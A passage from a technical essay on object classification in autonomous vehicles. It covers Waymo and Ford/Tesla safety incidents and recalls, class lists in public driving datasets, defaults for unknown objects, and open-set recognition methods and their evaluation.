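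The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three probably led California to act. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes three Waymo cars entering an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame and another trying to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, its second such halt of the year according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

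Waymo filed another recall on 19 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, that no collisions or injuries resulted, and that Waymo was still working on a remedy. Waymo has temporarily removed freeways from its cars' operational design domain.

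The June update did not solve the problem, but it is impossible to tell from the counts whether it helped. The filing lists 13 entries over 38 days in the spring, and Rivers reports 11 incidents over 40 days in the autumn. A fair comparison would require knowing how far the cars drove on freeways in each period and how many closures they passed. The autumn closures may also have looked different from the spring ones, because road crews can arrange cones, signs and vehicles in many ways. Software that has learned some layouts may still misread others.

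The attempt to pass the highway patrol probably involved a different gap. Police vehicles are familiar objects, but when several of them deliberately drive slowly across multiple lanes, the officers are signalling other drivers not to pass. A system that treats them as ordinary slow traffic will look for a way around. Rivers reports that the Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

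On the same day, Waymo filed a recall involving officers who direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, one of its cars followed an officer's directions, something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and the car had a collision. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November. The most likely explanation is that the software stopped applying the officer's command once it could no longer detect the officer. If so, this is nearly the reverse of Cruise's error, in which the software relied too heavily on a part of the bus that it could no longer detect.

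### When the category was not the problem

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for school buses with flashing red lights and then set off again too early. American drivers must generally stop while the lights flash, because children may be crossing. The recall did not involve a missing class, since the cars had already responded to the buses.

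The company had also designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drove on to get out of the way. Police issued 12 citations for this behaviour between September and November 2025, and no collisions resulted. Waymo's update stopped the rule about priority vehicles from overriding the rule about remaining stopped.

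Each rule was sensible on its own, and the software had identified the bus well enough to apply both. Adding school buses to the taxonomy, or dividing them into finer classes, would not have determined which rule should take priority.

Later events make this diagnosis less certain. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query on 9 November 2026 to determine whether the update had been adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the update. Either the update did not fully resolve the conflict between the two rules, or something else also makes the cars pass buses, possibly trouble recognising lights or stop arms. Outsiders can test a company's own diagnosis of a defect mainly by watching whether the incidents continue.

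The table gives the size of each recall and the stage that most likely failed.

| Recall | Systems or vehicles covered | Stage that failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulated bus (23E-029) | 300 | Prediction | Software, March 2023 |
| Towed pickup (24E-013) | 444 | Prediction | Software, December 2023 to January 2024 |
| Utility pole (24E-049) | 672 | Category, combined with a gap in the map | Software and map, May to June 2024 |
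| Chains and gates (25E-034) | 1,212 | Detection or response | Software, November to December 2024 |
| School buses (25E-084) | 3,067 | Response, after a change to prediction | Software, November 2025; NHTSA is reviewing it |
| Flooded lanes (26E-026) | 3,791 | Response | Limits on where and when cars drive, April 2026 |
| Construction zones (26E-035) | 3,871 | Category, response or both | Software, June 2026 |
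| Closed freeway lanes (26E-086) | 4,488 | Not disclosed | No freeway driving; permanent remedy pending |

The totals rise mainly because Waymo's fleet grew. In each of the seven filings, the company estimated that 100% of the systems covered had the defect, since they all ran the affected software. The size of a recall therefore doesn't measure how often the defect caused trouble. The recall over the towed pickup covered 444 systems and followed two collisions, while the one over school buses covered about seven times as many systems and followed no collisions.

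### Driver-assistance systems and stationary vehicles

Driver-assistance systems can have a gap for a familiar object in a particular state, such as a stopped car. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes involving BlueCruise, a Ford system that steers and controls speed on certain highways while the driver watches the road. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of an interstate in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E, travelling at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone, hit a stopped Hyundai and pushed it into a stopped Toyota, killing the drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota. In both crashes, neither the Ford's driver nor the vehicle itself braked.

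Ford had designed BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control, which manages speed, not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph. The system classified a vehicle as stationary if the sensors had never detected it moving, so it treated a car it had followed to a halt differently from one that was already stopped when it came into range. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph rule.

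Ford adopted the rule because it was concerned about false alarms, as Uber was when it delayed emergency braking. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it also picks up reflections from signs, overpasses and bridge supports, which the software can mistake for stopped vehicles. The rule prevents some needless braking, but it also causes the cruise control to ignore some real vehicles.

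Automatic emergency braking, a separate system on the same cars, had no such speed limit for stationary vehicles. It required high confidence from the combined radar and camera data before acting. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence when approaching a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark.

The Philadelphia car recorded data for the two seconds before impact. With 2.0 and 1.8 seconds left, the system registered a moving vehicle ahead, probably a car that had just swerved round the stopped ones. It registered the stationary Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before impact, from 49 feet away. The camera had not detected a threat, so this detection probably came from radar alone, and the software's confidence was too low for it to request emergency braking. The software requested a driver warning in the last 0.2 seconds.

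The NTSB's own braking assumptions, a deceleration of 1 g after a delay of 0.2 seconds, make it possible to estimate how late this was. A car travelling at 71 mph covers about 104 feet per second, so

distance during the delay = 104 × 0.2 ≈ 21 feet

distance while braking = 104² / (2 × 32.2) ≈ 168 feet

The total is about 189 feet. The Ford was 209 feet from the Hyundai 2.0 seconds before impact, so it would have needed to start braking within about the next 0.2 seconds to stop in time. At the work zone's 45 mph limit, it would have needed only about 81 feet, and the 65 mph rule would not have applied.

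More than one stage failed in the Philadelphia crash. The system detected the Hyundai too late, and its confidence in the detection was then too low to trigger braking. Even without these failures, the cruise control would not have responded to the car at that speed. The San Antonio crash is harder to analyse because the BlueCruise module saved no data from it. The NTSB concluded that the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the crash, but it could not determine whether the failure was in detection or response.

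The NTSB attributed the probable cause of both crashes to the Ford drivers. The San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation display. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone.

Teslas using Autopilot, another driver-assistance system, had earlier driven into the sides of trailers as trucks crossed highways in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. The NTSB found that the Williston car's system was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path and did not identify this one. In Delray Beach, the system did not consistently detect and track the truck, and Tesla had not designed its collision warning and emergency braking for crossing traffic. Most taxonomies include trucks, but these systems were built mainly to handle the backs of vehicles travelling in the same direction.

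The Mountain View crash comes closer to involving an object with no class. In 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot left its lane on a California freeway and hit a crash attenuator, a device that crumples to cushion a vehicle's impact with the end of a concrete barrier. The NTSB found that Tesla's collision-avoidance systems were not designed to detect the attenuator and did not detect it. An earlier crash had crushed the attenuator, so it could not protect the driver. That damage probably does not explain the failure to detect it, because the systems were not designed to detect an intact attenuator either.

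A new federal standard for automatic emergency braking will cover some of these situations. According to the NTSB, it will apply to most new light vehicles from September 2029. Their systems must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at up to 62 mph, and must at least begin to brake at up to 90.1 mph. The NTSB calculated that if a car travelling at 74 mph began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph, making death much less likely.

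The standard would have applied to the circumstances of both Ford crashes. However, its braking requirements are also organised by class. They cover pedestrians and three situations where one vehicle approaches another from behind, so a manufacturer could satisfy them with a system that does not brake for a trailer crossing the road or for a crash attenuator.

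## How are the classes chosen, and what is "other" for?

A class is useful to a driving system when its members move in similar ways and the vehicle should treat them alike. Argo AI, a former developer of self-driving cars, applied this test in guidelines it wrote with the League of American Bicyclists. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Argo put cyclists in their own class in the guidelines because they behave differently from pedestrians and scooter users.

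People must also be able to label the class consistently. Developers usually hire many non-specialists and give them written definitions and example pictures, as Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) explain in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*. Some distinctions are still difficult, and *ROAD-Waymo* (2024), which adds labels for road users' actions and locations to Waymo's public recordings, relied on experts to settle every disputed label. The sensor also affects how easily people can identify an object. Ma and colleagues note that even humans struggle to find strollers in lidar points.

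A class also needs enough examples for training. Box counts can exaggerate the number of examples, because one object, followed as a single track, gets a box in many successive frames. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, counted 67,000 lidar boxes for cyclists in Waymo's public data, from only 620 tracks. Vehicles had 6.1 million boxes from 60,000 tracks. The number of examples also varies by place. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Argoverse 2*, report that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as common in Miami as in Detroit, so a developer that recorded only in Detroit might decide they were too rare for a class.

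### Four public class lists

Several companies have released labelled recordings for research, each with its own class list. nuScenes was recorded in Boston and Singapore, Waymo Open and Argoverse 2 in several American cities, and Cityscapes in 50 cities, mostly in Germany. Annotators labelled individual pixels in Cityscapes and drew 3D boxes around objects in the others.

| Dataset | Classes labelled | Classes scored | Treatment of everything else |
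|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 23 | 10 | Nine labelled classes become "void"; unlisted things get no box |
| Waymo Open | 4 | 4 | No box; a separate mark shows areas that nobody labelled |
| Argoverse 2 | 30 | 26 | No box and no general catch-all; labels stop 5 metres from the drivable area |
| Cityscapes | 30 | 19 | Leftover pixels get a void label, which scoring ignores |

A dataset can label many more classes than it scores. *nuScenes* (2020) merged similar classes and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 labels. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers all became "pedestrian". Nine classes, including animals, debris, strollers, wheelchairs and ambulances, became "void". A detector can therefore miss every stroller and wheelchair in the test recordings without lowering its score.

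Scoring also influences what researchers try to improve. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that most papers using KITTI, an earlier driving dataset, compared results for cars of medium difficulty and neglected the rare classes. The main nuScenes score averages over all ten scored classes, so bicycles count as much as cars, but it still leaves out the void classes.

One company may need several lists of classes. Waymo uses four classes for bounding boxes (vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs), 28 for camera pixels, 23 for lidar points and three for predicting motion. Ground animals and construction cones have pixel labels but no boxes. Waymo (2022) added the lidar-point labels partly because datasets with only boxes can leave out important information. In Argoverse 2, annotators label 30 kinds of object for detection, but the forecasting data has only five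 moving types and five static ones. Wheelchair users have their own class in the detection data but not among the moving types in the forecasting data.

Researchers can train and test on the classes in these lists, but we can't infer from the lists what a commercial fleet recognises. Waymo describes its public data as only a fraction of what it uses for training.

### How labelling teaches a detector to ignore things

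A detector learns from the unlabelled parts of an image as well as the labelled ones. During training, software compares the detector's output for each region with the annotators' labels, and a region without a label normally counts as background. The software then adjusts the network to reduce a penalty called the loss. A common loss for one region is

loss = −ln(probability given to the recorded answer)

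Suppose a stroller in a training image has no label, and the detector gives its region a probability of 0.8 for "pedestrian" and 0.2 for "background". Training treats the unlabeled region as "background", so the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. If the detector gave "background" a probability of 0.99, the loss would fall to about 0.01. Training therefore pushes the detector towards ignoring the stroller, even though "pedestrian" would have been a useful approximation.

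*Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020) measured this effect by randomly removing 10% of the labels from a training set. The detector found fewer of the unlabelled objects right after training on the images that contained them. Its detection rate for these objects still rose over the first five passes through the data, because it kept learning from labelled objects of the same classes. When a class has no labels at all, the detector can learn to find its objects only from known classes that resemble it, so the suppression is probably stronger.

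Labels can also be missing for classes on the list. Fong and colleagues found several missing labels in nuScenes when they watched videos of the labelled scenes. They also discarded boxes that contained no lidar or radar points, so a distant car visible only to the camera may count as background.

Researchers have tried several repairs:

- *Extending One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals* (2022) estimates how much each unlabelled area looks like an object and leaves likely objects out of the classification loss.
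- *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) pastes labelled objects onto a background made by enlarging a small patch of an image, which is unlikely to contain a hidden object.
- *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) finds object-like regions in the background, labels them "unknown" and trains the detector on them.

Leaving likely objects out of the loss only removes the penalty for detecting them, while labelling them "unknown" trains the detector to find them. Both methods depend on what the network has learned about the appearance of objects from the known classes, so they may miss a flat sheet of plywood.

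Benchmarks can avoid the problem by selecting their images. *Open-set object detection* (2024) describes OpenImagesRoad, a set of 228,153 images whose training portion excludes any image with an unknown object. This makes the test of new objects cleaner but removes a difficulty that developers face, since their own recordings already contain unlabelled objects.

### Fine classes, coarse classes and trees

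Fine-grained classes allow specific predictions, such as a child running after a ball, but each class has fewer examples and more similar classes to confuse it with. Ma and colleagues measured this drawback by training detectors on 18 nuScenes classes instead of the usual ten. They scored the detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects in each class with fewer false alarms. In the table, common classes have more than 50,000 labels each and rare ones fewer than 5,000.

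| Detector | All 18 classes | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 39.2 | 76.4 | 3.5 |
| CenterPoint trained with a class tree | 40.4 | 77.1 | 4.3 |
| CCF (lidar and camera, 2026) | 47.1 | 79.8 | 9.2 |
| Separate lidar and camera detectors, combined | 57.0 | 80.7 | 29.2 |
| The same combination with perfect camera labels | 77.1 | 85.9 | 73.6 |

The class tree gave each object three labels, such as "child", "pedestrian" and "object", so that the network could apply what it learned from common classes to rare ones. The tree added about one point to the score. It helped far more to combine a lidar detector, which locates objects well, with a camera detector, which classifies them better.

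The last row used the annotators' labels in place of the camera detector's output, and the score for rare objects jumped to 73.6. The lidar detector must therefore have put a box on most of the rare objects, and the main difficulty was naming them. This result covers only classes that had labels in training, so it does not show that the detector would box an object that training had treated as background.

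Fine classes are even harder to detect at a distance. Beyond 30 metres, the combined detector scored 63.9 for adults but 1.5 for children and zero for police officers and personal mobility devices such as scooters. A car at 45 mph can need about 40 metres to stop, so it may have to begin braking before its detector can distinguish a scooter rider from a pedestrian.

A tree of classes offers a way to act sooner. Suppose a classifier gives an object these probabilities: 0.35 for scooter rider, 0.30 for pedestrian, 0.25 for cyclist and 0.10 for vehicle. A flat list offers "scooter rider" with little confidence. In a tree that puts the three kinds of people under "vulnerable road user" (anyone on the road without a vehicle's body around them), the software can add their probabilities:

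0.35 + 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.90

The planner can then slow down and leave more room without knowing which of the three it is dealing with.

Some evidence suggests that mistakes stay within branches. In tests by Ma and colleagues, a detector called CMT scored 34.4 on construction workers. When they stopped counting a "construction worker" box as a false alarm if it lay on another kind of pedestrian, the score rose to 50.6. Also ignoring confusion with all other classes raised it only to 52.6. However, they did not test falling back to a coarser label, because the software discarded the coarse labels after training.

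A fallback also helps only if a planner should treat the members of a branch similarly. The nuScenes branch for movable objects contains barriers, traffic cones, debris and "pushable-pullable" things such as shopping carts. A barrier usually stays put, but a shopping cart can roll into the road, so a planner can predict little from the label "movable object".

### Classes defined by consequence

An alternative is to classify objects by what matters to the driving decision: whether they can move by themselves, whether a collision could hurt them or the people in the car, whether the car can safely drive over them, and whether they are attached to something else. A kangaroo would then be classified much like a pedestrian, and a pickup would be classified differently when it is being towed than when it is parked.

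Existing lists do this in places. The nuScenes instructions for annotators define debris partly by whether it is too large to drive over safely. Argoverse 2 and Waymo's pixel labels separate bicycles from their riders, because a bicycle without a rider will probably stay where it is. nuScenes also records an object's activity and pose separately from its class.

The harm from hitting an object is often harder to judge than what kind of object it is. An annotator can recognise a cardboard box in a photograph but cannot tell whether it is empty or full of bricks. The harm can also depend on the car's speed, since a branch that is harmless at 10 mph may be dangerous at 60. A wrong estimate of harm can be worse than no estimate, as in the Waymo collision with a utility pole that the software had probably scored as fairly safe to hit.

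Storing these properties alongside the class seems better than storing only one or the other. The tracker could then report that an object is tall, moving and attached to the truck in front, even if none of the classes fits it. When a property is uncertain, the planner can assume the more dangerous value, but doing so for every scrap of paper would make the car stop constantly.

### What "other" can mean

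A residual class may mean that nobody has labelled the object yet, that it fits no named class, or that it is too far away to identify. py123d's *Waymo Open Dataset*, documentation for software that converts driving datasets, lists both "unset" and "other" among the label codes for Waymo's motion data. These codes should not lead to the same behaviour. A distant blur may become a recognisable cyclist as the car approaches, so it makes sense to slow down and wait for more evidence. But if the object is a sofa and the system has no class for sofas, waiting until the car is closer will not help the system identify it.

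People need a catch-all label too. In *COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024), annotators marked some dashcam hazards as unknown, even though they worked with high-definition video and could take their time.

Developers can keep some information about an object by placing a residual class inside each branch. Waymo's lidar labels include "other vehicle" as well as "undefined", and its camera labels include "other large vehicle", "static" and "dynamic". A planner can predict that an "other vehicle" will follow the road and that a "dynamic" object will move, but "undefined" supports neither prediction. Some benchmarks instead use one label for every unfamiliar object. *WayPOP* (Mohan, Luz and colleagues, 2026) puts about 670 different objects into Waymo scenes and labels them all "unknown". This is convenient for measuring detection, but a vehicle using this scheme would need the same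 default response for a sofa and a loose horse.

An "other" class covers new objects only to the extent that they resemble the examples it was trained on. If those examples are mostly bins and trolleys, the classifier learns what bins and trolleys look like, and a kangaroo may still be a closer match for "pedestrian".

### One object, three defaults

The behaviour attached to "other" can matter more than the label. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph), and an unnamed object is 45 metres ahead in the next lane, 2.4 metres to the side of the strip of road the car will cover. The object is either standing still or moving towards that strip at 1.2 metres per second, a walking pace. The car can brake at up to 7 m/s², and the calculation ignores reaction time.

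| Default for "other" | Predicted path | Response if it is moving | Response if it is standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Stays 2.4 m to the side | None for 2 seconds, then full braking; hits the object at about 9 mph | None |
| Keeps its measured velocity | If moving, enters the car's path after 2 seconds; otherwise stays put | Brakes at once at 2.8 m/s² and stops 5 m short | None |
| May be a person | Could run in any direction at up to 3 m/s and enter the car's path after 0.8 seconds | Brakes at once, and harder if the object speeds up | Slows to about 25 mph |

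If the software assumes by default that an "other" object is static, as Uber's did in Tempe, the car reacts only when the object enters its path. By then the car is 15 metres away. Travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 7 m/s², it needs 15² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 16 metres, to stop.

The 25 mph figure for a possible person comes from a simple condition. If someone can enter the car's path in t seconds, a car travelling at speed v will get there first if it is closer than vt. If it is farther away, it must be able to stop, which takes v²/(2a) metres at a deceleration of a. Both conditions hold at every distance only if

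v²/(2a) ≤ vt, or v ≤ 2at

With a = 7 and t = 0.8, the limit is 11.2 metres per second, or 25 mph. This limit does not protect someone who runs into the side of the car. If the developer assumed a walking pace instead, t would be 2 seconds and the limit would be 28 metres per second, so the car would not need to slow down. How much this default slows the car therefore depends largely on how fast the developer thinks an unnamed object might suddenly move.

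Using the measured velocity avoids the worst result without slowing for every box beside the road, but the measurement has to be good. If the tracker wrongly reported that a stationary object was drifting sideways at more than 0.8 metres per second, the car would brake unnecessarily. Measured velocity also gives no warning that a person who is standing still is about to step out. A sensible compromise is to use measured velocity for every unnamed object and also consider that the object might be a person when its size and shape allow it.

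### Shared standards and new classes

ASAM, an industry association, publishes data standards for vehicle development. Its OpenLABEL standard defines a file format for labels and lets users link them to an ontology, a formal list of concepts and the relations between them. OpenXOntology provides shared definitions of road traffic concepts for use across ASAM's standards. These documents make data easier to exchange and compare, but developers still choose their own detectors' classes, and two companies using the same format can attach different behaviour to "other".

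Developers also have to decide whether to add a class after an incident. A new class makes sense for objects that vehicles will meet again and that require a different driving response. py123d's *Argoverse 2* lists classes for articulated buses and for "official signalers", people who direct traffic. Cruise's 2023 recall followed a collision with an articulated bus, and one of Waymo's two recalls of November 2026 involved an officer directing traffic by hand. The software change can be small. In the CenterPoint version that Ma and colleagues built, each new class needs only one extra layer. More training images also help, and raised the rare-class score of their camera detector from 16.9 to 23.5.

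Labeling is the expensive part of adding a class. Old recordings may already contain unlabeled objects of the new class, and training on them would teach the detector to ignore those objects. The developer has to search the recordings and either label the objects or exclude them from the loss. Even then, the detector may perform poorly on the new class. Every scored class in Argoverse 2 has at least 6,000 boxes, yet Wilson and colleagues report poor results for strollers, wheelchairs and dogs. An object can receive ten boxes per second in a 15-second recording, so 6,000 boxes could come from as few as 40 objects.

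More classes also make it easier for an object's label to flip between similar classes, which is dangerous if the tracker discards the object's history each time. A new class also does not fix failures in prediction or response, which caused several of the recalls. A better default for "other" could help with both mattresses and ladders, while a mattress class could help only with mattresses. Adding a class is therefore worthwhile mainly when the object is common enough to learn and needs treatment the default cannot provide, such as obeying a person who is directing traffic.

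## How can a classifier tell that none of its classes fits?

Developers can't add a class for every object that might appear on a road, so a classifier needs a way to reject an object that fits none of its classes. Most research on this problem starts with a picture of a single object and a classifier that already separates the known classes well. The methods compute a score and compare it with a threshold, and they differ mainly in how they compute the score.

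### Open space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) first formally defined the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They treated each image as a point in a space of measured features and considered one class at a time, such as "dog". The training examples of dogs occupy a small part of this space. The region far from them is open space, where there is no good reason to apply the label.

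Let f(x) be 1 wherever a classifier labels the point x "dog" and 0 everywhere else. Let O be the open space, and let S be a large ball containing both O and all the dog examples. The open space risk is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx ÷ ∫_S f(x) dx

The denominator is the total volume that the classifier labels "dog", and the numerator is the part of that volume in open space. A risk of 0.9 means that nine-tenths of the space labelled "dog" is far from any known dog.

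A plain linear classifier has a risk close to 1. It separates dogs from other known classes with a flat boundary and labels everything on one side "dog", however far away. Suppose the training examples fit inside a ball of radius r, which sits at the centre of a larger ball of radius R. Volume in d dimensions grows with the dth power of the radius, so the risk is about

1 − (r/R)^d

With 10 features and an outer ball only twice as wide as the inner one, the fraction of the outer ball's volume that lies outside the inner ball is 1 − 1/1,024, or about 0.999. Deep networks often use hundreds of features, and a linear classifier places no limit on the outer radius R.

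Scheirer and colleagues' remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second boundary parallel to the first and applies the label only between the two. As the ball grows, the share of it that lies between the boundaries approaches zero. But the region between them still extends forever in the directions parallel to the boundaries, so some points very far from any dog keep the label.

A classifier could reduce its open space risk to zero by accepting only near-copies of its training examples, but it would then reject most new pictures of dogs. Scheirer and colleagues therefore defined open-set recognition as minimising R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_O is the open space risk, R_E is the error on the training data, and λ sets the balance. The definition is weak for road use because open space risk measures volume, and unknown objects do not spread evenly through feature space. A fox probably lies right beside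 the dogs, where a low open space risk gives little protection.

### Scores from the classifier's own outputs

The scores that need the least computation use numbers the classifier already produces. A common baseline is the largest softmax probability. Bendale and Boult reported in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) that a threshold on this probability improves open-set recognition somewhat, but does not stop a network from confidently labelling "fooling images", which people don't recognize as any object.

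Two other scores keep the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. One is simply the largest logit. The other is the energy score, which combines all the logits:

E(x) = −T ln[exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

Developers often set the constant T to 1. The energy is then the negative of a quantity called the log-sum-exp, so a familiar object has a high log-sum-exp and a low energy. The table shows the three scores for the two sets of logits from the earlier softmax example and for a third set.

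| Logits (car, cyclist, pedestrian) | Largest softmax value | Largest logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.936 | 4 | 4.07 |
| (−4, −7, −8) | 0.936 | −4 | −3.93 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 0.333 | 4 | 5.10 |

Any log-sum-exp threshold between −3.93 and 4.07 separates the first two inputs, while no softmax threshold can. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* derives a formula that links the three scores:

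ln(largest softmax value) = largest logit − log-sum-exp

This is −0.07 for both inputs, because the subtraction removes the overall level.

The third input matches all three classes strongly, as a picture of a cyclist and a pedestrian in front of a car might. A softmax threshold would reject it before the other two inputs, whereas an energy threshold would reject it last. Which behaviour works better seems to depend on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) reports tests in which softmax did best on ResNet-50d, energy on MobileNetV3 and the largest logit on Swin Transformer.

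Energy has another weakness, which *TriScore* (2026) tries to correct. A trained classifier may give one class consistently higher logits than another, even when the evidence for it is no stronger. If "car" logits are usually high, an unknown object that looks vaguely like a car can get a better score than a clear picture of a cyclist. *TriScore* measures the average logits on known images and subtracts them before calculating the energy.

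### Distances, extreme values and reconstruction

Distance methods use the features that a network computes just before its logits. The Mahalanobis method, for example, starts with an ordinary trained classifier and calculates the mean feature vector μ_k for each class k. It also calculates a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. For a new object with features z, the squared distance to class k is

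d_k² = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

The software rejects the object if the nearest class is too far away. The covariance matrix gives more weight to differences in features that vary little. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3. An object that differs from the mean car by 3 units is three standard deviations away if the difference is in the first feature, but only one if it is in the second.

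A limit on this distance confines each class to a bounded region of feature space, which a linear boundary does not do. Researchers have also changed training so that known classes form tighter clusters. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) describes networks that pull the examples of each class towards a prototype, a representative point for that class. Some networks learn the prototypes, while others use prototypes fixed in advance. One design pushes the prototypes towards the edge of the feature space, because unknown objects tend to land near the centre.

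OpenMax, the method that Bendale and Boult proposed, uses distances to revise the classifier's scores:

1. For each class, average the activation vectors (the network's internal outputs) of the training examples.
2. Measure how far each training example lies from its class average, and keep the largest distances.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to those distances.
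4. For a new object, use the curve to judge whether it lies farther out than a genuine member of the class would, and reduce the class's score accordingly.
5. Give the amount removed to an extra "unknown" class.

Suppose the scores for car, cyclist and pedestrian are 4, 1 and 0, but the object is so far from the average car that the software moves 90% of the car score to "unknown". If the other scores stay the same, the car score falls to 0.4 and "unknown" gets 3.6. Softmax then gives "unknown" a probability of about 0.875. The method focuses on extreme distances because it must decide where a class ends, and little can be learned from a typical car about how unusual a real car can be. Sun and Dong report that researchers gradually abandoned such fitting because it required a lot of computation, and that simple thresholds on softmax remain common.

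Reconstruction methods train a network to compress an image and rebuild it. The network is trained only on known classes, so it should rebuild an unknown object less accurately. In a version by Oza and Patel, the network rebuilds the image once under each known label. Training rewards good reconstructions under the correct label and bad ones under the others, and the software rejects an object as unknown if the error is too large under every label. These methods work only if the network has not learned to rebuild images in general. A network that can copy any edge or texture may rebuild a kangaroo accurately even if kangaroos are not among its known classes.

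### Training on outliers

A developer can also collect pictures of other things and train the classifier to be unsure about them. In this approach, called outlier exposure, the usual loss applies to known objects, and each outlier adds a penalty proportional to

−(1/K) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_K]

The penalty is smallest when all K classes get the same probability. With three classes, the minimum is ln 3, or about 1.10. If the classifier instead gives an outlier the probabilities 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, the penalty is about 2.40, so training pushes it away from that confident answer.

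The result depends heavily on the choice of outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that an energy-based version of this training has the same ideal solution as a two-way classifier that separates the known training images from the training outliers. That solution does not cover objects that resemble neither.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, showed the same dependence with an extra "unknown" class. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but performed poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

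Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved the detection of new classes on most of their benchmarks, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed. On a road, a classifier trained this way could reject more boars as unknown but recognise fewer pedestrians in unusual clothes.

### How researchers measure success

Most papers report AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95% recall. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen known object scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unknown one, with ties counting as half. A perfect method gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5, though many papers multiply the figure by 100. The false-positive rate at 95% recall is the share of unknown objects that the software accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known objects.

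Suppose four known objects have familiarity scores of 9, 7, 6 and 3, and four unknown objects have scores of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The known object has the higher score in 12 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. To accept at least 95% of the known objects, the software must accept all four, including the one that scored 3. It then also accepts the unknown objects that scored 8 and 4, so the false-positive rate is 50%.

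The value of a warning depends on how common unknown objects are, but neither measure reflects this. If 100 out of 100,000 objects are unknown, a method with a false-positive rate of 60% at 95% recall flags 40 of them, along with 4,995 known objects. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

### Better classifiers, better rejection

Researchers had reported steady progress on open-set benchmarks for years. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tested how much of that progress came from the rejection methods. They trained classifiers on some classes of standard image collections and held back the others as unknowns. Across three methods and several collections, accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with AUROC for detecting the unknown ones.

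They then improved the ordinary training of the simplest methods by using longer runs, more varied images and softer target labels. The table shows the AUROC, multiplied by 100, on two of the collections.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold, original training | 67.7 | 57.7 |
| Softmax threshold, improved training | 90.1 | 82.7 |
| Largest logit, improved training | 93.6 | 83.0 |
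| ARPL + CS, as published | 91.0 | 78.2 |
| ARPL + CS, improved training | 93.9 | 82.5 |

ARPL + CS, then a leading specialised method, learns points representing "otherness" and generates artificial unknowns. With improved training for both methods, ARPL + CS and the largest logit differed by only 0.03 points in average score across six benchmarks. Most of the apparent advantage of ARPL + CS had come from better classification.

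The link between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its ability to detect unknown ones is weaker across very different networks. On ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 known classes, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for those that did not. Within one family of networks, it was at least 0.99. Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate classifiers also have better calibrated probabilities, so their low confidence is a more reliable sign that no known class fits.

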